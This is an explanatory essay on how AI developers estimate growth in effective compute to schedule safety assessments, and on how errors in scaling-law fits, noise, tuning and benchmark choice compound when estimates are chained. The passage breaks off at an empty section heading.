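# Error accumulation in chained estimates of effective compute

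## What does it mean to say one model has four times the effective compute of another?

Effective compute measures how far an AI model has advanced, expressed as a quantity of computation. Developers train each generation of models on more hardware than the last, and they also improve the architecture, data and training procedure. A count of arithmetic operations leaves out these improvements. Effective compute accounts for both the hardware and the improvements by estimating how much training computation an older, fixed method would have needed to match the model's performance. One model has four times the effective compute of another if the older method would have needed four times as much computation to match it.

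From 2023, several AI companies wrote this ratio into their safety policies. Because full dangerous-capability assessments are slow, the companies planned to repeat them whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. In these assessments, developers test, for example, whether a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, or could do AI research by itself. Staff have to estimate the growth because they can't measure it directly. A company that compares each new model only with the one before must multiply its estimates to find the total growth, which also compounds their errors. The total can be badly wrong even when each comparison looks accurate, and if it is too low, the company postpones an assessment that was due.

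### From loss to compute

Training compute is the number of operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its performance is usually measured by its loss on text outside the training data. At each position in that text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 nats means the model assigned the correct token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e^(−2), about 13.5 per cent.

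Loss falls with compute in a regular way as long as nothing else changes. "Nothing else" means the recipe: architecture, optimiser, data mixture, settings, everything that fixes how a model is trained apart from its scale. To find the regularity for one recipe, engineers train a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that all share the recipe, and fit a curve to the results. The usual form is

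L = A · C^(−α) + E

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A, α and E are constants that come out of the fit. Researchers call this curve a scaling law. The first term shrinks as compute grows. E, the irreducible loss, remains however much compute the developer adds under that recipe.

The curve also works backwards. Solved for compute, it becomes

C(L) = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

Now choose one recipe as the baseline, meaning the recipe whose curve does the converting. Put in the loss of a new model, which may come from a quite different recipe, and the formula returns the compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. That is the new model's effective compute. Divide it by the compute of an earlier model and the quotient is the effective-compute multiple:

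M = C(L_new) / C_old

If the earlier model used the baseline recipe, it is on the curve, so the denominator is its actual training compute. If it used another recipe, the denominator is its effective compute under the baseline.

In an invented example, a graph plots loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and counted in units of 10^25 FLOP. The baseline curve has A = 0.40, α = 0.15 and E = 1.60. Its loss falls from 2.00 nats at one unit to 1.96 at two and 1.925 at four, and it flattens towards a floor of 1.60 that it never reaches. The earlier model used one unit and lies on the curve. The new model used two units and a better recipe, and its loss is 1.925, about 0.035 nats below the curve. A horizontal line drawn to the right from the new model's point meets the curve at four units, so the new model has four times the effective compute of the earlier one. A factor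 of two comes from using twice as much compute, and the other factor of two comes from the better recipe.

Comparing models by effective compute rather than loss accounts for the fact that the same drop in loss takes more compute at some points on the baseline curve than at others. In this example, a fall of 0.075 nats from the earlier model's position takes four times the compute. Much further down the same curve, where the baseline has reached 1.80 nats with about a hundred units of compute, another fall of 0.075 nats would take about 23 times more. The whole fourfold step is under 4 per cent of the loss, so small errors in the fitted curve matter. The multiple is always relative to a stated baseline, since another recipe has a different curve and may give a different multiple for the same two models.

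Loss on ordinary text is the simplest measure of performance, but others can be used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a public commitment on when to test models and when to pause. Its first version (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and offered loss on a test set as one way to track it. A footnote in the 2024 version was more exact. It defined a K-fold increase as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what a K-fold scale-up of the baseline model's training compute would have produced. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets close to its safety concerns, including coding and science, but called the matter an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric. Changing the measure changes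 what L stands for, but the inversion and the division stay the same, provided that performance on the new measure also follows a smooth curve in compute.

The 2024 definition covers only pretraining. Anthropic had no metric for later gains from fine-tuning, better prompting or software that lets a model use tools, and counted those in calendar months.

### Why developers wanted the number

Spacing assessments by growth in effective compute seemed like the way to focus testing where capability was growing. Assessing every model a developer trains wastes effort on near-copies of models that have already passed. Assessing on fixed dates ignores how much changed between them, since one training run may bring a tenfold jump in effective compute in half a year and another almost none. Counting raw operations would catch larger training runs but miss better training methods.

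Anthropic explained in 2023 that a developer could pass a dangerous level of capability before anyone noticed, because developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model in the middle of training takes effort, and serious tests probably require their own fine-tuning. It therefore intended its tests to give a warning somewhat below the level of real concern, and it promised to test at least once in every fourfold increase in effective compute, so that no model could go far past the warning before the next test. It aimed for a 6x gap between warning and danger, deliberately wider than the 4x testing interval.

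Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the warning. Its successors can reach four times its effective compute before the next assessment, and the dangerous level is six times. That leaves a factor of 1.5 as a buffer for both the training that continues while the tests run and any error in the estimated multiple. If the estimate is 4 but the true multiple is above 6, the whole buffer is used up before the tests begin.

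In an October 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on empirical observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not produce a figure it was confident in. It thought the risk was minimal while capability grew smoothly with scale. The policy that took effect that month kept the 4x interval but dropped the 6x buffer, on the grounds that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how wide the buffer should be.

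### The triggers in the developers' own texts

The 2023 version calls for an evaluation "after every 4x jump in effective compute", during training if necessary, and another every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic did not specify which model to measure the jump from. It wrote that higher levels of risk might require more frequent evaluations, such as every 2x. It explained why the buffer should be larger than the interval, but did not show how it arrived at the factor of four.

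OpenAI chose a smaller step in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), planning to run its evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind stated an aim, not a commitment, to evaluate its models for every sixfold growth in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since rewritten these documents, so the figures show only how they first meant to space their tests.

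Anthropic's 2024 revision measured the fourfold gain against the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A less demanding preliminary assessment determined whether a new model was "notably more capable" than that one. A model met this standard if it showed a gain of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work (efforts to draw out what a model can do) had accumulated. Anthropic doubled the interval from three months because it found that the shorter one led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

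Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary for a model below the threshold, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment anyway. An estimate that was too low could therefore lead Anthropic to skip an assessment, at least until the calendar rule applied.

In the same document, Anthropic estimated for a different purpose that between 2018 and 2024 the compute behind frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. Together, these amount to nearly twelvefold growth in effective compute a year, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months. A developer moving at the field's average speed would therefore have reached the six-month limit slightly before the compute threshold, and the compute rule would have mattered mainly for developers moving faster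 than that.

Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both repeat the fourfold trigger, the reference to the last comprehensively assessed model and the definition by K. Version 2.2 also keeps two other uses of the unit from 2024. If an assessment put a model just under a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could cap further training at less than the default 4x. Once a model required the stricter ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would not train another of comparable or greater capability, defined as 1x or more in effective compute, until that standard was in place.

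Anthropic no longer uses this rule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, has no effective-compute trigger and mentions the fourfold figure only in the changelog entry for 2024. Anthropic most probably removed the trigger in the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026 that began the version 3 series, since the entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 record no removal. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, such as the *Risk Report* (2026) of August. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

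No number defines "significantly". The newest model is still compared with those already analysed, much as in 2024, but by judgement instead of a multiple of effective compute. In version 3.4, effective compute appears in only one example. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a 3x gain in compute and a 3x gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together make a 9x "effective scaleup". At the doubled rate, the gain over the same time would be 81x.

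The organization that wrote the fourfold trigger has retired it. Any developer that wants to say by how much a new model exceeds the last one it examined still faces the same estimation problem, whether or not a threshold depends on the answer.

### Three ways to apply a fourfold rule

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model, M0, and then trains M1, M2 and M3, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. This step is realistic, since 1.8x is about three months of progress at the nearly twelvefold yearly growth just mentioned.

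The developer could judge each model only against its predecessor and assess when that single multiple reaches 4. Or it could keep a running product. Call each estimated multiple between a model and its immediate predecessor a link, and the product of successive links a chain; the developer then assesses when the chain since M0 reaches 4. It could also skip the intermediate models altogether and estimate one multiple between the newest model and M0. That is a direct comparison. If every estimate is exact, the three designs give these figures:

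| Model | Multiple over its predecessor | Chain since M0 | Direct comparison with M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| M2 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| M3 | 1.8 | 5.83 | 5.83 |

If each model is compared only with its predecessor, none comes near 4x, and the rule never triggers, even at M10, which has 357 times the effective compute of any model the developer has assessed. The same happens with any steady step below 4x. The chained estimate and the direct comparison both pass 4x at M3. A developer who looks only at finished models overshoots the threshold, because the ratio goes from 3.24 at M2 to 5.83 at M3, just inside the old 6x buffer. The 2023 wording also applied during training, so the test would have come earlier, when M3 reached about 1.23 times the effective compute of M2.

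A calendar rule limits the harm. With a new model every three months, a six-month limit would require an assessment at M2 even if the compute rule did not. It helps less when a developer takes all three steps within six months, which is the case the compute rule was meant to cover.

The predecessor rule fails even though the multiples in the table are exact, because it compares each new model with its predecessor instead of the last assessed model. Better measurement can't fix this, so the rule has to be rewritten. Anthropic's 2023 wording allowed the mistake because it didn't specify which model a "jump" should be measured from. Its wording from 2024 on names the last assessed model as the reference.

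The other two designs both measure the right quantity, total growth since the last assessment, but the developer estimates it differently in each. Their columns agree in the table because the example assumes exact estimates, all made with one baseline. In practice, links contain errors, and developers change recipes as they go. Chaining is still convenient because teams routinely compare an improved recipe with the current one, so the links take almost no extra work. A direct comparison means going back to an older recipe and perhaps training more models with it.

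Anthropic's texts did not settle whether to compare two models directly or to multiply estimates along a chain of models between them. In its 2024 footnote, Anthropic wrote only of scaling up "the baseline model's training compute". The natural reading is that the baseline is the last assessed model and that the new model is compared with it directly. But a team that multiplied the estimates for each link since that model and reported the product could also have claimed to follow the policy.

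## How large is the error in a single comparison?

In a careful, roughly fourfold comparison on a public scaling ladder, random variation adds an error of a few per cent, and the choice of fitted curve adds up to about 20 per cent. Poor tuning can add a similar amount, and using a different measure of performance can change the multiple by a factor of several. Most of these errors arise because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in compute.

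### From an error in loss to an error in compute

Taking logarithms of the inverted scaling law gives

ln C = (ln A − ln(L − E)) / α

and differentiating with respect to L gives −1/(α(L − E)). For small errors, then,

log error in compute ≈ loss error / (α(L − E))

The log error is the error in the natural logarithm of the compute or of a multiple, so a log error of 0.2 is about 22 per cent. Because of the minus sign, a loss reading that is too high makes the compute estimate too low. The product α(L − E) is the number of nats by which the loss falls when compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. It is small because α is small, and it shrinks further as a model's loss approaches the floor E. In the invented example, where the new model had a loss of 1.925 nats, the product is about 0.049, so an error of 0.01 nats in the loss shifts the effective compute by about 23 per cent.

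The error is a little smaller on real ladders. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tests a small change to rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use to track how far apart two tokens are. RoPE rotates parts of the model's internal vectors at fixed rates, and LeRoPE lets training adjust those rates, which adds 32 parameters. Because the gain was only a few per cent of compute, the team had to work out how precisely a ladder can convert loss into compute. They trained five models with RoPE and five with LeRoPE, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on a corpus of web text called C4. Fitting the scaling law to the RoPE ladder gave A = 26.4, α = 0.0574 and E = 0.641, with compute in FLOP.

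On that curve, the largest RoPE model has a loss of about 2.32 nats. L − E is then about 1.68 and α(L − E) is 0.096, so an error of 0.01 nats in the loss becomes an error of 0.104 in log compute, or 11 per cent of compute. For the smallest model in the ladder, which has a loss of about 3.41 nats, the same 0.01 nats is an error of only 6.5 per cent. For a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest, the error would be about 14 per cent, if the fitted curve still held that far out.

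### Five points and three parameters

The formula assumes the curve is known. In an appendix, Karypis and colleagues found that their ladder barely constrains the irreducible loss, E. They fixed E at a series of values and refitted the other two constants each time. For every E from 0.3 to 1.0, the fitted curve had a root-mean-square error below 0.006 nats on the five points.

The table lists these fits and the gain each implies for LeRoPE, which is the factor by which RoPE's compute would have to rise to match it. The last column is a separate calculation for a much larger hypothetical step, from an earlier model at the top of the ladder with a loss of 2.317 nats to a new model at 2.182 nats. It gives the multiple between the two models if every curve passes exactly through the earlier model's point.

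| Assumed E | Fitted α | Typical miss (nats) | LeRoPE's gain at 217M parameters | LeRoPE's gain at 2.5B parameters | Multiple for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.0038 | 1.089 | 0.982 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.0018 | 1.065 | 1.008 | 4.2 |
| 0.641 | 0.057 | 0.0005 | 1.047 | 1.031 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.0022 | 1.024 | 1.063 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.069 | 0.0055 | 0.989 | 1.118 | 4.8 |

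At the largest size, the implied gain varies by almost 0.14 depending on E. Some of the values are impossible. LeRoPE had a lower loss than RoPE at every size, so its gain must be above 1, but the curve with E = 0.3 gives 0.982 at the largest size because it passes below RoPE's measured loss there. Karypis and colleagues wanted to measure differences of 0.003 to 0.010 nats, and the curve can miss the measured losses by just as much.

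A fourfold step is much bigger than LeRoPE's gain, so misses the size of that gain matter less, but the shape of the curve matters more. The same new model is 4.0 times the earlier one if E is 0.3 and 4.8 times if E is 1.0, a log difference of 0.18. A new model at 2.197 nats would reach the 4x threshold if E is 1.0 but only 3.4x if E is 0.3. If a developer estimates 4.0 when the right answer is 4.8, the error uses up nearly half of Anthropic's original 1.5x buffer, measured in logarithms. For a 1.8-fold step, like those between M1, M2 and M3, the two values of E give 1.8 and 1.93.

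Run-to-run noise seems too small to move the best-fitting E across the whole range, although Karypis and colleagues argue that it could. The standard deviations they measured between repeated runs were at most 0.002 nats, while the curves at the two ends of the range miss by 0.0038 and 0.0055 nats, compared with 0.0005 for the best fit. Noise of that size makes values of E between about 0.5 and 0.8 believable, which puts the new model's multiple between 4.2 and 4.5. The wider range is still worth considering because the true curve may not be a power law with a constant floor.

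The fits have similar slopes at the top of the ladder but flatten at different rates. The slope there, α(L − E), is 0.101 with E = 0.3 and 0.091 with E = 1.0, because a larger E comes with a larger α and the two changes nearly cancel. The sensitivity formula therefore converts an error of 0.01 nats into an error of 10 to 12 per cent in compute on any of these curves. But a developer can't reliably use such a ladder to estimate a multiple that depends on how the curve bends beyond its last point.

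Adding structure to the fit did not help much. Karypis and colleagues fitted RoPE, LeRoPE and a third method together with one shared floor. The best E was 0.643, the gains changed by at most 0.001, and the range of acceptable floors stayed as wide as before because the three curves are nearly parallel. They attribute the problem to the range of scales their ladder covers. A curve with a sharp break in its slope fitted worse than the ordinary scaling law and produced gains below 1. A sum of two power laws plus a floor has five parameters, so it would pass through five points even if it were the wrong model.

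More points only partly solve the problem. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, on a denser ladder of models from about 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They could fit the sum of two power laws plus a floor shared by all the optimisers. But Karypis and colleagues, using a closely related ladder, reported that the exponent in their simpler single-power-law fit still ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the assumed floor.

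### Joining the dots instead

Karypis and colleagues' main estimator, adapted from Ferbach and colleagues, avoids the fitted curve. It draws straight lines between neighbouring ladder points on a graph of loss against the logarithm of compute, and reads the baseline's compute off those lines. The lines match the measured loss exactly at the trained sizes. For LeRoPE, this method gives a gain of 1.034 at the largest size, compared with 1.031 from the best-fitting power law, and the two methods never differ by more than 0.009.

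Reading compute from a straight line between two points on a loss curve gives too high an estimate, because the curve bends upwards and the line lies above it. This bias is severe when the points are far apart and the loss is plotted against raw compute. A logarithmic compute axis makes the curve straighter and the bias smaller.

Beyond the last point, the bias changes direction. LeRoPE's largest model had a lower loss than any RoPE model, so the team had to extend the final segment downwards. The extended line falls at a constant rate while the true curve flattens, so it reaches any given loss at too little compute and the multiple comes out too low. Karypis and colleagues therefore call their top figure conservative. The effect is negligible for a 3 per cent gain but grows with the size of the gain. If their best-fitting power law were exactly right, the extended line would put a new model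 with four times the effective compute of the ladder's largest at only about 3.6 times.

An underestimate is conservative when a researcher is claiming an improvement, but not when a developer is deciding whether a test is due. Training ladder models larger than the new model would remove the need to extend the line, but it would be expensive.

### Random error

Training the same recipe twice with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, gives slightly different final losses. Karypis and colleagues measured this with three seeds at each of two model sizes. At 217 million parameters the standard deviation was 0.0010 nats for RoPE and 0.0019 for LeRoPE, and at 608 million it was 0.0009 and 0.0004. By the sensitivity formula, these are equivalent to about 0.4 to 1.5 per cent of compute. Seed noise can therefore exceed a claimed gain of 1 per cent, but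 it hardly matters to a fourfold multiple. These measurements don't cover the two largest models in the study, which were trained only once each, and a developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice just to measure seed noise.

Researchers can sometimes reduce this noise by giving both recipes the same seeds and comparing within each seed, which cancels the noise the two runs share. Karypis and colleagues did this and describe the runs' fluctuations as strongly correlated, but their figures support this in only some comparisons. When they compared LeRoPE with a version of RoPE that rotates more slowly, the gap between the two varied by 0.0008 nats across seeds, where independent runs would have given about 0.0028. Against the default RoPE, the gap varied by 0.0019, where independent runs would have given 0.0021. At 608 million parameters, matching seeds brought no visible benefit.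 Three seeds are too few to explain these differences, but the method seems likely to work best when the recipes are nearly the same. Successive generations of a commercial model differ in data and size as well as in architecture, so their runs may share little noise.

The test text is also a sample. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens are independent, a test set of one million tokens gives the average loss with a standard error of about 0.003 nats, equivalent to about 3 per cent of compute at the top of the RoPE ladder. Tokens from the same document are correlated, so a real test set must be larger to be as precise. Scoring both models on the same text removes part of the error, since a hard passage is hard for both.

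Benchmarks are noisier than loss, which matters because Anthropic planned to track performance on tasks close to its safety concerns. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. They also scored copies of a model saved during training, called checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the science questions of ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points, although training was almost finished. A developer can convert this variation into compute by dividing it by the slope of accuracy against log compute. If a fourfold increase in compute raised accuracy by 5 points, an error of 1 point would shift the estimated compute multiple by about 32 per cent.

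Heineman and colleagues also used models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion. Across 30 tasks, prediction error tended to rise with the noise in the large model's score, with a correlation of 0.65. Noise accounts for under half of the variation in prediction error, so a low-noise benchmark can still have a misleading curve. The researchers recommend averaging over neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no extra training.

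Statisticians usually estimate the combined effect of such noise by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data points with replacement and refitting the curve many times to get a spread of answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a large bootstrap from a comparison of ways to select training text. The team trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets and refitted each scaling law 4,000 times. They give intervals for the loss and accuracy curves, but only single figures for the compute multipliers, which they obtained by averaging the ratio of the two datasets' compute over a range of accuracies. Inverting each pair of refitted curves would have given an interval for the multiplier as well, and a developer could do the same with its own ladder.

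Bootstrapping measures only how much the answer depends on which points were sampled. Every refit uses the same formula, the same compute counts and the same baseline settings. If any of these is wrong, all 4,000 answers share the mistake, and the interval can be narrow but centered on the wrong number.

### Miscounted models

Building a ladder requires the compute of each model, which researchers usually approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Counting parameters is not trivial, as the best-known scaling study shows. In that study, known as Chinchilla after its main model, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and data. Critics questioned the reliability of their fit in 2023 because of its wide confidence intervals, and in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data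 to find out why Chinchilla's different methods gave inconsistent results.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) calculated the parameter counts of 50 Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. Every count differed from the published one, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. The paper then refitted the scaling law with each set of counts, and none of its five constants changed significantly.

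When researchers deliberately distorted the counts to test how much errors would matter, multiplying every count by the same factor changed the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. This kind of error cancels out of an effective-compute multiple if the developer counts the earlier model in the same way. Otherwise, the whole error goes into the multiple.

Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model caused a larger error. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the addition from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the exponent for model size rose from 0.199 to 0.481. The smallest model had 42 million parameters. A fixed addition bends the curve because it is a large share of a small model and almost none of a large one. A similar error can occur in practice if two teams disagree about whether to count the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. In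 the RoPE ladder, counting the embedding parameters multiplies the size of the smallest model by 2.7 and the largest by only 1.07.

A third distortion, an error that grows with model size, changed the exponent in inverse proportion to its strength. The same kind of error in compute directly distorts the multiple. If every true tenfold increase is recorded as 11.2-fold, a true multiple of 4 becomes about 4.3. Random errors in the counts mostly widened the uncertainty.

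### Poorly tuned models

Someone has to choose each recipe's settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). If the baseline's settings are bad, its curve lies too high and every new recipe looks better than it is. To avoid this, Karypis and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each method at the three smaller sizes. All the methods shared the same best values, so the comparison at those sizes is fair as far as the learning rate goes.

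Another setting, the base, mattered more. It determines RoPE's rotation rates and is normally 10,000. Karypis and colleagues also trained the baseline with a base of 500,000, a value used for models that read long texts. At 217 million parameters, this improved the baseline's loss with all three seeds and shrank LeRoPE's lead from 0.0066 to 0.0027 nats. With a base of 2,048, the lead was 0.0134 nats. By the sensitivity formula, the same new recipe is worth about 2, 5 or 11 per cent of compute when the baseline's base is 500,000, 10,000 or 2,048 respectively.

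Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect with weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Decreasing it over the course of training, instead of keeping it constant as usual, improved some of their optimisers by about 10 per cent in compute. If a comparison used one of these optimisers as its baseline, a 1.4x advantage over the version with constant weight decay would be about 1.27x over the improved version.

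Under-tuning the new recipe makes its compute advantage look too small. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) added a step to a standard transformer that normalises its internal state and mixes an earlier state back in. With its own tuning, the altered model's compute advantage grew from 1.12x at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25x at 10^20. With the standard model's settings, its loss was 0.0078 nats worse at a small size, and the advantage no longer grew with scale. Using those settings made the loss of other variants up to 0.026 nats worse. On the RoPE ladder at a similar number of parameters, these differences would be worth roughly 6 and 22 per cent of compute, though the two teams used different data. Once each architecture had its own settings and a rule for lowering the learning rate with size, searching again over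 the remaining settings moved the multiplier by at most 3 per cent.

Bad settings cause an error when a team measures a recipe's gain on small, hastily tuned models and assumes the same gain for a large run that engineers have tuned with more care. The estimated multiple is then too low. If a developer instead measures the loss of a finished model, bad settings aren't a measurement error, because that model really is worse.

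Tuning errors also distort the estimate more when they vary along the ladder. Karypis and colleagues did not have enough compute to search for learning rates at their two largest sizes, so they extrapolated from the smaller ones. Ferbach and colleagues did much the same for the largest models on their ladder. Suppose the extrapolated learning rate raised the biggest RoPE model's loss by 0.005 nats. On the extended straight line, the estimate for the new model would rise from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. The sensitivity formula accounts for only about 5 per cent of that 11 per cent increase. The rest arises because the last segment of the line slopes less steeply when the loss at its large-model end is too high.

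### The measure of performance

All these errors are for a developer who has already settled how to measure performance. Loss on ordinary text is not a fair measure when the training data changes, because a model trained and tested on easier text has a lower loss without being better. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* therefore compared datasets by accuracy on ten standard benchmarks. With the paper's preferred method of selecting documents, the multiplier over unfiltered data averaged 4.7x. On one pool of web text, it ranged from 1.8x on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4x on the easier half of the ARC science questions.

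In one case, even the direction of the change depended on the benchmark. When the team selected text to resemble a separate set of 39 benchmarks, the multiplier over unfiltered data was 13.5x on the easier ARC questions and 0.5x on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The average over the ten benchmarks was 3.1x. These estimates come from fitted curves and are uncertain, but a bad floor or an unlucky seed could not produce anything close to a 27-fold difference. A developer tracking the easier ARC questions would have scheduled a new assessment at once, while one tracking PIQA would have concluded that effective compute had halved.

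## How do errors add up along a chain of comparisons?

The total error in a chain depends on how the errors in its links are related. Independent random errors partly offset each other, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of links. A bias that recurs in every link adds up in proportion to the number of links. An error in one model's measured loss can cancel out, but only if the developer uses the same measurement and baseline curve for the links on both sides of that model.

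### From a product to a sum

Let M0 be the last assessed model and M1 to Mn the models trained since. Write m_1 for the true multiple between M0 and M1, m_2 for the one between M1 and M2, and so on, and ε_1, ε_2, … for the log errors in the developer's estimates. Each estimate is the true multiple times e^ε, so the chain is the true total times a string of such factors, and taking logarithms gives

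ln(chain) = ln(m_1 · m_2 · … · m_n) + ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n

The log error of the chain is the sum of the log errors of its links. Percentage errors don't add in this way. If five links are each overestimated by 22 per cent, the chain is 2.7 times the true total, which is 170 per cent too high rather than the 110 per cent found by adding the percentages. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) likewise treats relative errors as an approximation for products and logarithms as exact.

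Each link also splits into a sum, because part of a model's gain comes from extra compute and part from a better recipe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the term compute efficiency for the recipe's part, which is the same kind of ratio as LeRoPE's gain over RoPE. In logarithms,

ln(link) = ln(ratio of training compute) + ln(compute efficiency)

when the earlier model lies on the baseline curve. A developer can count its own compute, so nearly all the error is in the efficiency.

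A uniform counting error cancels, as it does with the distorted counts of Schaeffer and colleagues, so counting errors matter mainly when the method changes. If a developer starts including embedding parameters after training M2 and doesn't recount M2, the whole discrepancy enters the link between M2 and M3. That error stays the same size however many links follow.

The rest of the arithmetic uses an invented example. After assessing M0, a developer trains five more models, each with 1.38 times the effective compute of the one before, so M5 has five times the effective compute of M0. Each link's log error is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two-thirds of the link estimates are within a factor of 1.22 of the truth. Seed noise on the RoPE ladder would give a log error of only about 0.02 per link. Poor tuning, a badly placed irreducible loss or a noisy benchmark can cause an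 error closer to 0.2.

### Independent errors

If two errors are independent, a positive value of one makes a positive value of the other no more likely. Their product averages zero, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. For n links with the same standard deviation σ,

standard deviation of the chain's log error = σ√n

With five links and σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the chain's log error is 0.447. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of chains have a log error within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or 0.876, which is a factor of 2.4 either way. The true total is 5x, so the 95 per cent range for the developer's estimate is 2.1x to 12x. For a single estimate with σ = 0.2, the range is a factor of about 1.5 either way.

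Surveyors have the same problem when they use levelling to find the height of a distant point. They set up an instrument between two graduated rods, read the difference in height, move on to the next pair of positions, and add up the differences. According to NPTEL's *Error Propagation in Leveling*, a set of engineering course notes, the error in the final height is proportional to the square root of the number of instrument setups.

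The noise in a loss reading doesn't depend on how far the model has advanced, so a 1.2x link can have as much random error as a 4x link. If the developer had covered the same fivefold growth in ten links instead of five, each with an error of 0.2, the chain's standard deviation would be 0.632 and the 95 per cent range about 3.5x either way. A company that trains new models often and compares each with the last therefore gets a worse estimate of total growth than one that makes a few large comparisons of the same quality.

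### Errors that repeat

If every estimate in the chain is 5 per cent too high, the log errors are identical, so none of them cancel. The chained estimate is then 1.05^5 = 1.28 times the true total after five links and 1.63 times after ten. If every estimate is 5 per cent too low, the chained estimate is 0.77 of the true total after five links and 0.60 after ten.

With a random error of standard deviation σ and a log bias of b in every link, the root-mean-square error of the chain is

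√(nσ² + n²b²)

In the example, where σ is 0.2, a bias of 5 per cent per link exceeds the accumulated random error only after about 17 links. In a carefully measured chain with a random error of 0.02 per link, the same bias exceeds the random error from the first link. Training each model with more seeds reduces σ but not the bias b.

A developer's estimates can be biased in either direction. Adopting only the changes that looked good in its own tests pushes the estimates up, while extrapolating a straight-line baseline to estimate each new model pushes them down. If the baseline ladder were shaped like the RoPE ladder of Karypis and colleagues and ended at the previous model, extrapolation would turn a true 1.8x step into about 1.75x. Three such steps would multiply to 5.3x, when the true total is 5.8x.

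Errors also repeat when every link relies on the same imperfect standard. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects the ten in series. If the reference is 0.1 ohm off, all ten resistors are off by 0.1 ohm in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent gives 0.32 ohm, which JCGM calls incorrect.

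Every comparison in a chain of models uses the same baseline curve. Suppose three models lie beyond the top of the RoPE ladder, and each has 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before on the fitted curve, which has an irreducible loss of 0.3. On a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.0, which fits the ladder only slightly worse, the same three steps are 1.93x, 1.95x and 1.97x. The total is 5.8x on the first curve and 7.4x on the second. In natural logarithms, the curves differ by 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 on the three links, which adds up to 0.24. Combining these differences as if they were independent would give 0.14.

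JCGM's remedy is to treat the shared instrument's calibration as a separate input with its own uncertainty. A developer can do this by writing the whole chain as a function of the measured losses and the curve's constants, then changing E in every link at once to see how far the total moves.

In precise levelling, Geisler and Papo split the error from rods that do not stand quite vertical into a systematic part, which depends on the difference in elevation, and a random part, which depends on the number of observations, among other things. Errors from baseline curves and loss readings differ similarly. The gap of 0.24 between the two curves depends only on how far the models have moved down the curve, so it would be the same whether the developer covered that distance in one step or thirty. Noise in the readings depends on how many readings go into the chain.

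### Readings that cancel

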